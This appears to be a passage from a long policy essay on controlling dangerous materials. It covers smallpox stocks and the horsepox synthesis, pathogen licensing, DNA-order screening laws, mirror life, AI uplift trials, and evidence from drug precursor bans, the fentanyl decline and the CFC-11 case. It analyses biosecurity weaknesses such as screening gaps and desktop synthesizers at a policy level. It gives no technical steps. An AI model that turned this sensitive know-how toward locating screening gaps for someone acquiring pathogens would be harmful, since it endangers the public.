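Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) led a vaccination campaign that ended natural transmission in 1977. The last person infected naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia. The following year, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had escaped from a laboratory in her building. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

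Dozens of laboratories still had the virus in their freezers. WHO persuaded them to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s only two declared collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta keeps the American stock, and Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia, keeps the Russian one. WHO inspects both sites, and its advisory committee reviews all research on the live virus.

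Smallpox after eradication was the nearest that biology has come to physical scarcity. The virus had no natural source left and nobody knew how to make it, so repealing every law on smallpox would not have made it available to buy. The two freezers that held the official stocks still needed guards and inspectors, as plutonium does. WHO also had to rely on what governments declared. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive.

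Governments had planned to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus in the 1990s. Scientists first sequenced its complete genome so that research could continue without the virus, and published the sequence early in the decade. Publishing it seemed harmless at the time, because nobody could make DNA anywhere near that long. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, then repeatedly postponed the destruction to allow more work on vaccines and drugs.

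Published genetic sequences gradually became a substitute for physical samples of a virus. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had made poliovirus, which has a far smaller genome than smallpox, from its published sequence. In 2015 a WHO advisory group concluded that destroying the smallpox stocks could no longer eliminate the risk of the disease returning. A Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans then synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not considered a threat to people. Evans told WHO's committee in late 2016, and the news became public in July 2017.

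Evans said he wanted, among other things, to end the argument over whether anyone could do this. His commercial partner hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics, including Gregory Koblentz, replied that a safer vaccine already existed and that the work would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox. Both sides agreed that the demonstration removed any remaining doubt. Whether it was a warning or a disservice depends on who still had doubts, which nobody can measure.

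WHO already had rules that forbid anyone to make the smallpox virus from its sequence and forbid every laboratory except the two official ones to hold more than a fifth of its genome. The rules are recommendations, so they need national laws to make them binding. In the United States, unauthorised possession of the virus has carried a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison since 2004.

The horsepox work thus changed the kind of scarcity that protects people from smallpox, although the stored samples of the virus remained secure. Custody of those samples keeps *A* high, but the cost floor now also depends on skill and on *B*, which consists mostly of what law and enforcement add. Synthesis has also complicated the argument about destroying the stocks. Supporters of destruction can say that scientists no longer need to keep a virus they could remake, and opponents can say that destruction would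 now bring little security. Destruction would still rule out an accident or a theft at the two laboratories.

Eradicating smallpox also had an unavoidable drawback, because countries then stopped routine vaccination and most people alive today have no immunity to the virus. Some governments therefore keep large stocks of vaccine, which would limit an outbreak but don't make the virus scarcer.

### Licences for dangerous pathogens

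Other dangerous microbes still live in animals, soil or patients, so nobody can confine them to two laboratories. Governments instead license the laboratories that work with them.

The American rules grew out of two failures. In 1995 a man with far-right connections bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. He had broken no law on pathogens, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress ordered controls on transfers the next year. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians, killing five people, and Congress extended the controls to possession. Laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must now register with the government, and their staff must pass security checks.

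The FBI concluded that the anthrax came from a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender was someone any licensing system would probably have approved. Licensing makes it harder for an outsider to get a sample, but it does much less to stop a trusted employee from misusing one.

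British laboratories must notify the Home Office before they keep listed pathogens, and the police can inspect their security. China sorts pathogens into four classes and requires approval for work on the most dangerous ones. The European Union has common rules to protect laboratory workers but largely leaves security against theft to national law.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, as the chemical treaty does, but it has no international inspectorate like the OPCW. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose company secrets without catching cheats. The claim that inspections would miss cheats is stronger in biology than in chemistry, because a small laboratory working on weapons can look much like one doing innocent research.

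American research policy has begun to move away from lists of pathogens, which have the same weakness as lists of chemicals. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the White House issued rules on 28 July under which research is assessed by what it could lead to, rather than by whether it involves a pathogen on a limited list. The new rules should cover dangers that no list names, but scientists and officials will have to judge each case, and they will not always agree.

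### Screening DNA orders

Once someone can use a genetic sequence in place of a physical sample, the companies that make DNA become a control point. Most laboratories order their DNA from these companies by sending them a sequence. Before accepting an order, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real researcher with a reason to want it.

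Bostrom proposed making DNA synthesis a monitored service of this kind, provided by a few closely watched suppliers. The industry had already moved partway toward this in 2009, when several large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common checks. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls the consortium well-intentioned but notes that companies and laboratories still regulate themselves. *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic*, an article in Science|Business, reports that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found serious gaps in the screening then in use, though DNA companies called the test flawed.

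Voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage, because they pay for software and staff and may lose customers to competitors that don't screen. This is why big American suppliers have asked Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone.

### What the law required in late 2026

| | DNA orders | Desktop synthesis machines |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Researchers with federal life science funding must use certified suppliers, in stages until October 2027. Purely private buyers are exempt | The same researchers must buy certified machines, which refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised |
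| United Kingdom | The government's guidance of October 2024 asks suppliers to screen orders and customers, but is voluntary | The guidance also covers manufacturers, again voluntarily |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty. A proposed law would bind all suppliers | The proposed law would require a built-in screening mechanism |
| China | There appears to be no general duty to screen | The biosecurity law of 2021 requires buyers to register listed equipment, which could include these machines |

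American policy took sixteen years to reach this point. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first official guidance, which was voluntary, to 2010. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. They took about a year and a half, and in the meantime it was unclear exactly which rules applied.

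The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

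That last penalty is well designed, because a university has far more to lose than one researcher and will check its own staff. But it works only on people who want federal money. A private company or individual that doesn't seek it has no duty under the policy, and neither does a supplier that sells only to such customers. The policy adds nothing directly to *t* for those buyers, and their supplier will screen them only if it finds it simpler to screen everybody.

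Scientists welcomed the policy with similar reservations. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the reaction (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that companies will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules cover only newly made desktop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it.

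Desktop machines matter because they move DNA synthesis from the supplier's building to the customer's. A company that ships DNA can refuse each order, but a company that sells an ordinary machine decides only whether to sell it and then can't see how it is used. *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* (Arms Control Association, 2025) judged national and international rules on the machines inadequate. The new American rule requires the machine to get approval for each job, which makes it something like a supervised service again. Introducing this rule while the machines were still fairly new was much easier than it would be after every laboratory had bought one, which is the lesson of the glass in Bostrom's story.

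Congress could extend screening to private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the main Senate bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, and would test them with audits and mock attacks. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that a House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in June, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative already aims for a combined bill in the next one. Until a bill becomes law, a future president can rewrite the screening policy without Congress.

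The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) would regulate the seller rather than work through the buyer's funding. Only people with a "legitimate need" could obtain listed products, including worrying sequences. For each sale, the supplier would have to confirm the customer's identity, ask about the intended use and judge whether the need was real. For regular customers, it could rely on an earlier check for up to five years. It would have to refuse a suspicious order and report it within 24 hours. National inspectors could make test purchases, and governments could fine a company up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

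The Act would also delegate to the Commission the power to amend the list of products. Amending it this way should be much quicker than adding Novichoks to the chemical schedules was.

On paper this is the stronger system, but it is still a proposal. As of June, no European law regulated purchases of synthetic DNA (Euronews, 2026). The screening rules are a small part of a long bill about medicines and industry, and Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) shows that governments were then divided over an issue unrelated to biosecurity. A companion law on releasing modified microbes is further along, but it does not contain the screening rules. Negotiators are due to begin final talks on that law on 7 December, according to Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026).

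A country with strict rules is still vulnerable if other countries lack them, because DNA is light and easy to post. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of foreign companies that sell to Americans. This could work well for large exporters, including Chinese ones, but a company that sells only at home would have no reason to screen.

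### How much coverage is enough?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work. More than 80 per cent of DNA and machine suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise worrying sequences in realistic tests. Honest customers should still get their DNA cheaply and easily. To keep one careless supplier from undoing the work of all the others, policies should also leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't tell which suppliers might let an order through.

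The last goal makes the others more valuable. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and 90 per cent of those would recognise a dangerous one. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would then face a 72 per cent chance of discovery (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), while a buyer who knew which suppliers to avoid would face no such risk. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping the gaps secret, but one leak or one successful order could reveal a gap to others.

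If companies and governments don't publish how well each supplier performs, customers and legislators can't easily tell whether screening is improving. Confidential testing by an agency such as NIST is a reasonable compromise, provided the agency has the money to do it.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly covers screening and laboratory rules in a chapter on prevention. Its next four chapters cover detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding to it and recovering from it. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, and they don't depend on finding every supplier.

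### Mirror-image life

Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image organism would use the opposite forms throughout. The building blocks it would need are very rare in nature, but chemists can make them. Researchers already use mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could be useful in medicines.

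Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems and natural predators evolved to deal with ordinary life. They also concluded that nobody could count on the shortage of mirror nutrients to keep it from spreading in the wild. They thought making one was at least a decade away.

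The signatories, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for such work. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. Scientists, funders and officials discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on mirror cells. Restraint has so far come mainly from researchers and funders rather than from binding law.

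The building blocks of mirror life are scarce because industry makes little of them, and they will probably become easier to get if mirror medicines succeed and chemical companies start producing them in bulk. For now, mirror life is out of reach because nobody knows how to make it. This gives the scientists who identified the danger an unusual advantage, because they did so before anyone had a product to sell or a programme to defend. Their public warning is close to the mapping that Ćirković suggested and carries the same risk, since it also tells people what to look for.

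Few laboratories could attempt to build a mirror cell, so a voluntary agreement might hold for years. Deciding where research should stop is harder. Each step towards a mirror cell can have a peaceful use of its own, and some scientists want to draw the line much earlier than others.

### Is skill a lasting barrier?

Many specialists think people worried about biological weapons pay too much attention to genetic sequences and pathogen samples. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and found that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge had constantly held their programmes back. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet moving work from one institute to another could take years, even with written instructions and experienced staff. Secrecy made this worse by keeping colleagues from learning from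 each other.

Aum Shinrikyo, the usual example among private groups, spent years and a good deal of money on biological weapons before it turned to sarin. In 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo that its members believed to be dangerous, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Investigators later found that the group had used a harmless strain found in animal vaccines. Its failure is therefore evidence that controlling samples matters, as well as skill.

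The horsepox work is just as hard to interpret. WHO's committee reported that it had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time. But Evans's laboratory had decades of experience with related viruses, so a newcomer could have failed at work that looked routine there.

Skill may be the main barrier today, but nobody can put it in a freezer or stop it at a border, as they could a material. It also becomes less scarce as biology advances, because companies turn difficult tasks into kits, machines and services, and universities train more people every year. Governments want this to happen, since the same skills produce vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) argues that technical barriers are falling too quickly for the authorities to keep up.

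Artificial intelligence may speed this up by giving beginners some of the advice that used to come from experienced colleagues. In 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners tested AI models and expert virologists on practical laboratory problems. The experts averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities, and the best model scored 44 per cent.

A written test does not show whether a beginner can do the laboratory work. A randomised trial in summer 2025 gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out a series of laboratory tasks, with or without help from AI models. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The trial had too few completions to rule out a modest benefit, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that hands-on skill was a barrier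 in 2025, but much weaker evidence about late 2026, because AI models have improved a great deal since.

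## How well does scarcity created only by law hold?

As skill becomes easier to acquire, more of the restraint on biological and chemical weapons will have to come from law. Much of the measured evidence on how well legal controls on materials work comes from the illegal drug trade. Drug makers depend on chemicals that industry produces cheaply for legitimate uses, so the scarcity they face is created almost entirely by law. Researchers can measure how a shortage affects prices, hospital admissions and arrests.

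### What drug precursor laws have achieved

For *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray searched thirteen databases and kept 26 studies that compared conditions before and after a government acted. The studies cover 37 interventions against the ingredients of methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. Most were new laws, and two were closures of companies that had diverted chemicals to drug makers. They judged 14 of the interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

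| Target of the intervention | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 5 | 5 |
| Sales in shops and pharmacies | 7 | 18 |
| A company diverting chemicals | 2 | 0 |

Even some of the successful retail controls had narrow effects. When Mississippi required a prescription for certain cold medicines in 2010, the police found at least 50 per cent fewer illegal laboratories, but the price of methamphetamine didn't change. Users could apparently buy as much as before from other suppliers.

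The best results were much larger. Prices doubled, hospital admissions fell by half, reported drug use fell by about a third, and the reviewers found no evidence that users switched to other drugs. The effects lasted much longer for some drugs than for others.

| Drug | Intervention | Duration of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | Typical effective intervention | 4 months to 2 years |
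| Cocaine | US law of 1989 | 1 to 2 years |
| Heroin | US law of 1989 | 2 to 5 years |
| Cocaine | US rule of 2006 | At least 7 years |

Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine recovers fastest because its makers can easily change ingredients and move production. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer chemical substitutes and are more tied to particular places. The 2006 cocaine rule may have lasted so long because it restricted a substitute for a chemical covered by the 1989 law. American production and exports of that substitute had surged in the years before the rule.

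One of the three main problems with the ineffective interventions was that some restricted a chemical drug makers weren't using. In 2005, for instance, the United States extended its controls on a heroin ingredient to mixtures that contained it, but heroin makers had probably been using the pure chemical, and the market didn't react. The reviewers reasonably add that the rule may have prevented heroin makers from switching to the mixtures later.

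Other laws affect only small producers. Limits on pharmacy purchases are a nuisance to someone making methamphetamine at home, but large producers get their ingredients elsewhere.

The remaining failures happened because suppliers found new sources or routes. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, better-organised groups bought the ingredients in neighbouring countries that had not tightened theirs. A study by Freylejer and Orr, which the review includes, measured this kind of switching in the United States. State laws passed between 2004 and 2006 raised the cost of making methamphetamine inside the country by 114 to 190 per cent. The price to users rose by only about 30 to 55 per cent because more of the drug came from Mexico, and it rose least near the border. The cost-floor model predicts this, since raising the cost of one route has no further effect once another is cheaper.

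These findings are less secure than the number of studies suggests. Much of the review's evidence comes from twelve studies led by the researcher James Cunningham. Giommoni's earlier article, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (2024), examined these studies and found that similar laws had oddly uneven effects. It also found that the studies sometimes made premature assumptions about when a law would begin to work and neglected other explanations for sudden changes. The 2025 review suggests a good test of the most impressive result. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the American rule of 2006 disrupted production, cocaine should have become scarcer in other countries too.

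Twenty of the 26 studies come from the United States, and the newest intervention dates from 2010. Since then, chemists have created unlisted ingredients solely to get around the lists. None of the studies examines in any depth how strictly governments enforced their laws, so they can't show whether the longest-lasting effects came from better rules or more policing. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what it takes to keep an input scarce by law.

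### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government cut off a large part of the supply of methamphetamine ingredients, and Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
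| Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent, but the two economists found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

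The 1995 shortage is unusually clear evidence that scarcity created by regulation can be severe but brief. The government had removed a source of chemicals but not the demand for the drug, and the tripled price gave others a strong incentive to find a new source. Even at the worst of the shortage, buyers could still get the drug, though it was weak and expensive.

Giommoni and colleagues count this action and a federal law of August 1995 as separate successes. The two came within months of each other and affected the same market, so the studies can hardly separate their effects, and the 14 successes may include one disruption counted twice.

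Another disruption to the methamphetamine supply had a much longer effect. In 2007 Mexico closed a pharmaceutical company that it accused of importing ingredients illegally. Reported past-year use of the drug in the United States fell by 35 per cent and had only partly recovered when the data ended in 2014. The effect of removing one big supplier can therefore last a few months or several years, and nobody has shown how to predict which.

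### Did a shortage of chemicals reduce fentanyl deaths?

No study in the review covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years, to about 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 they had fallen by over a third, which almost nobody had expected.

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue that a major disruption in the illegal trade caused much of the fall. They combine several kinds of evidence. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, the fentanyl content of seized powder dropped from around 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024, and seizures also declined. Inter-American Dialogue (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that complaints about shortages on Reddit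 rose in July 2023, spiked later that year and remained high in 2024.

The fourth piece of evidence is that deaths in Canada began to fall at about the same time, even though its drug policies are very different. In the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the paper, explains why this made him and his colleagues think of China. Mexican producers make the fentanyl that kills Americans and Canadian producers make what kills Canadians, but both buy ingredients from China. He thinks something happened there, "whether it was official action or otherwise".

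The paper's argument is weakest on the cause of the disruption, which it describes only as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". China and the United States announced a joint crackdown on chemical suppliers in November 2023, months after deaths had begun to fall. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports that Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the paper, suspects China began its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations between the two governments were still poor and China would have wanted to publicise its efforts. China's embassy says the government closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025, but an employee of a Chinese chemical manufacturer told the newspaper that selling controlled chemicals was still "not much trouble".

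In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026), Peter Reuter, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, still regards a supply shock as a major factor but calls the Chinese explanation less certain.

#### The case against a supply shock

Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, leads the most detailed criticism. If weaker fentanyl caused fewer deaths, stronger fentanyl should have caused more. To test this, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) compared the DEA's national purity figures with death rates in each region, first while purity was rising and then while it was falling.

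| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purity of seized powder, whole country | +102% | −55% |
| Fentanyl death rate, Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Fentanyl death rate, Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| Fentanyl death rate, South | −15% | −47% |
| Fentanyl death rate, West | +9% | −44% |

Purity doubled in the first period, yet deaths fell everywhere except in the West. In the second period, purity and deaths fell together, but so did many other things as the country recovered from the pandemic. To show how misleading such correlations can be, the team compared overdose deaths with consumer price inflation, which is not a plausible cause of them. The correlation was 0.63, higher than the 0.37 that the *Science* paper had reported for purity.

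Part of the rise and fall in the DEA's figures may reflect which samples it tested, because in 2023 and 2024 the agency concentrated on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy. *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, an article in the magazine Filter, adds that weaker drugs do not necessarily mean fewer drugs, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users.

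Dasgupta and colleagues had only 15 months of data for the first period and 12 for the second, too few to rule out a modest effect. They also mainly challenge the purity series, and other evidence doesn't depend on it. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found that fentanyl levels fell among people entering treatment in Chicago between 2023 and 2025. A shortage could explain the decline, but so could people deciding to use less.

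#### Other explanations

Many states were past their worst before the supposed shock. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, counts 45 whose death rates peaked before mid-2023. He and other critics point to several causes that could have worked together:

- wider distribution of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and better access to treatment
- users taking smaller amounts, smoking instead of injecting, or not using alone
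- fewer young people starting to use opioids, and the deaths of many of those at greatest risk
- the end of the pandemic and of the government payments that came with it

The payments theory comes from Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh, who found that overdose deaths surged after each of three rounds of payments to households. Stobbe (2026), in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*, quotes a drug policy expert who sees merit in both the payments theory and the supply theory but says neither proves causation.

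Midgette and Reuter tested two of the public health explanations and found the changes behind them too small. The share of emergency calls in which somebody had given naloxone before the ambulance arrived rose only from about 16 per cent to 20 per cent. A reform that let more doctors prescribe a treatment for addiction increased the number of prescribers by more than a quarter but hardly changed the number of patients receiving it.

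Official death counts also suggest that the cause was something specific to opioids like fentanyl. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), a China specialist's testimony to Congress, gives figures showing that 25,623 fewer people died of overdoses in 2024 than in 2023, and that deaths involving synthetic opioids fell by 25,041. Those opioids account for about 98 per cent of the improvement. A general recovery from the pandemic should have reduced other overdose deaths more than that. But changes in how people use fentanyl would fit the figures as well as a shortage would, and Liu considers a supply shock plausible but not settled.

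#### A rebound in the West

If there was a fentanyl shortage, it may already have ended in the western United States. In *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on 3 December 2026, Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026) examined urine tests from people in treatment for addiction. Fentanyl levels in the West fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the summer of 2024, then rose by 268 per cent over the next two years, to about 50 per cent above where they started (0.41 × 3.68). Levels in the other three regions were still 34 to 65 per cent lower than in early 2023.

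This is partly because western users have moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. But suppliers could hardly have sold so much stronger fentanyl if they were still severely short of ingredients. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug prohibition, had predicted that producers would turn to other countries for ingredients or to different opioids. The continued low levels elsewhere are harder to explain that way.

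On the most favourable reading, pressure on chemical suppliers in one country, China, saved tens of thousands of lives, and the effect has lasted about three years in most of the United States. That would be far better than the 1995 result, and Maryland Today's *Study* notes that the decline has already lasted longer than experts expected. The effect would also depend on China's willingness to continue, much as the price of gallium does. Some of the researchers worried in January that American tariffs might lead China to relax its policing.

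### A banned gas in the atmosphere

The best-documented recovery of a ban after a serious violation involves CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. CFC-11 destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so governments agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every UN member has since joined. Developed countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and the deadline for developing countries was 2010. Because the ingredients remained cheap and the methods were old, CFC-11 was scarce only by law.

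Emissions didn't stop in 2010, because old foam and refrigerators keep leaking gas for decades. But they should have declined slowly, and scientists could check this from the air. If *B* is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, Δ*B* is its change over a year and τ is the average time before sunlight destroys it, then the year's emissions are

$$E = \Delta B + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

CFC-11 has a mean atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, so sunlight destroys roughly 1.9 per cent of the gas each year. Until 2012 the amount fell by only about 0.9 per cent a year, which means leaks were replacing about half of what sunlight destroyed. After 2012 the decline slowed by half.

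Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (*Nature*, May 2018) that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the new source had to be in the north, and other pollutants arriving with the gas at a station in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia. Old foam does not suddenly leak faster all over the world, so the most likely explanation was that somebody had started making CFC-11 again.

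Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using the gas. They used it mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well.

It took another year to locate the emissions more precisely. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma record spikes of pollution when the wind blows from the mainland. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues combined those spikes with weather models to work out where the gas came from. Their *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rest remains unexplained, since large parts of the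 world have no station close enough to detect a source.

China's government at first said the illegal production it had found was far too small to account for the measurements. Its inspectors had seized only tens of tonnes. But the government also sent teams to foam factories across the country, closed illegal plants, tightened supervision of the raw materials and began prosecutions. Atmospheric measurements soon showed an effect.

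| Period | Global emissions of CFC-11 per year | Emissions from eastern China per year |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2008–2012 | About 54,000 tonnes | About 6,000 tonnes |
| Mid-2010s | About 67,000 tonnes | About 13,000 tonnes |
| 2019 | About 52,000 tonnes | About 5,000 tonnes |

By 2019, emissions had returned to their level before the violation. This has helped the ozone layer, but foam made during those years still contains a great deal of the gas and will release it slowly.

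#### Why the ban recovered

Measurement at a distance was essential. Scientists in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan could sample the air without anyone's permission, so no company could avoid detection by leaving its factory out of a declaration. The inspectors who missed Syria's hidden chemical weapons for ten years had no comparable way to detect them from a distance.

Because industry could make foam without CFC-11, the treaty could ban almost all production instead of regulating it. Any large-scale new production was then a violation whatever its purpose, much as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been a "red light" under the 1946 plan for atomic energy. The Chemical Weapons Convention can't ban most precursors in this way, because industry still needs them. Substitutes also kept the temptation to cheat small, because a foam company that broke the law saved some money on materials but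 could have stayed in business without doing so.

None of this would have mattered if China had refused to act, but it had several reasons to cooperate. The production was already illegal under Chinese law, it brought the state no strategic benefit, and other governments could raise the matter at every meeting of the treaty's members. China had also received international money to close its CFC factories, which made continued production embarrassing. But a government that has secretly ordered a weapons programme would have to enforce the ban against itself.

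The system was also slow. The first published warning came six years after the rise began, and it took another year to locate much of the source. Ozone recovers over decades, so this delay did limited damage.

### From markets to weapons

Drug laws and the CFC ban both succeed by reducing the total amount of a substance that is used or released. A law that halves methamphetamine use prevents a great deal of harm, and a few tonnes of illegal CFC-11 make almost no difference to the ozone layer. But a control on catastrophic weapons can fail even if it stops nearly everyone, because a single group that gets through could cause a catastrophe.

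Suppose that a control stops each attempt to get a material with probability *b*, and that *n* groups try once each, independently of one another. The number of successful attempts falls by the fraction *b* on average, however many groups there are. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$P = 1 - b^n$$

| Share of attempts the control stops | 1 group tries | 10 groups try | 100 groups try |
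|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A drug law that stopped 90 per cent of purchases would be far more successful than anything in the review. But if ten groups were seeking a catastrophic weapon, a law that worked equally well would probably fail to stop all of them.

The price effects of drug laws also carry over poorly to catastrophic weapons. Drug laws work largely by making a habit too expensive for users, most of whom have little money and buy often. A tripled price would matter little to a group that needed to make one purchase for an attack it had planned for years. Drug sellers had to wait for the market to recover in 1995, but such a group would not have to wait, because it would need only some of what was still on sale.

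Other differences favour the weapons control. The table shows that the chance of a success depends heavily on *n*, the number of groups that try, and very few people seem to want to cause a catastrophe, compared with the millions who want drugs. If a control stops 90 per cent of attempts, reducing the number of groups from ten to five lowers the chance of a success from 65 to 41 per cent. Deterrence can achieve a lot when *n* is small. Bostrom expected little from making such people rarer, but he was allowing for there being far more of them than a given technology would need.

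Weapon seekers also lack a mass market. When methamphetamine ran short, thousands of customers were ready to pay whoever solved the problem, and any solution soon spread to competitors. A group planning an attack has to pay for its own search for a solution, can't advertise for suppliers and is unlikely to learn from another group's secret failure. Such a group would therefore probably adapt more slowly than drug markets recovered. A government with a weapons programme avoids most of these difficulties.

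Enforcement is also stricter for weapons than for drugs. Police forces accept that they will miss most drug sales, but they and the intelligence services will spend heavily to investigate a single credible report of a weapons plot. A dealer who sells to drug makers for profit may refuse or report a customer who seems to be planning mass murder. When a drug maker is arrested, somebody else will take over for the money, but arresting the members of a small fanatical group may end the attempt.

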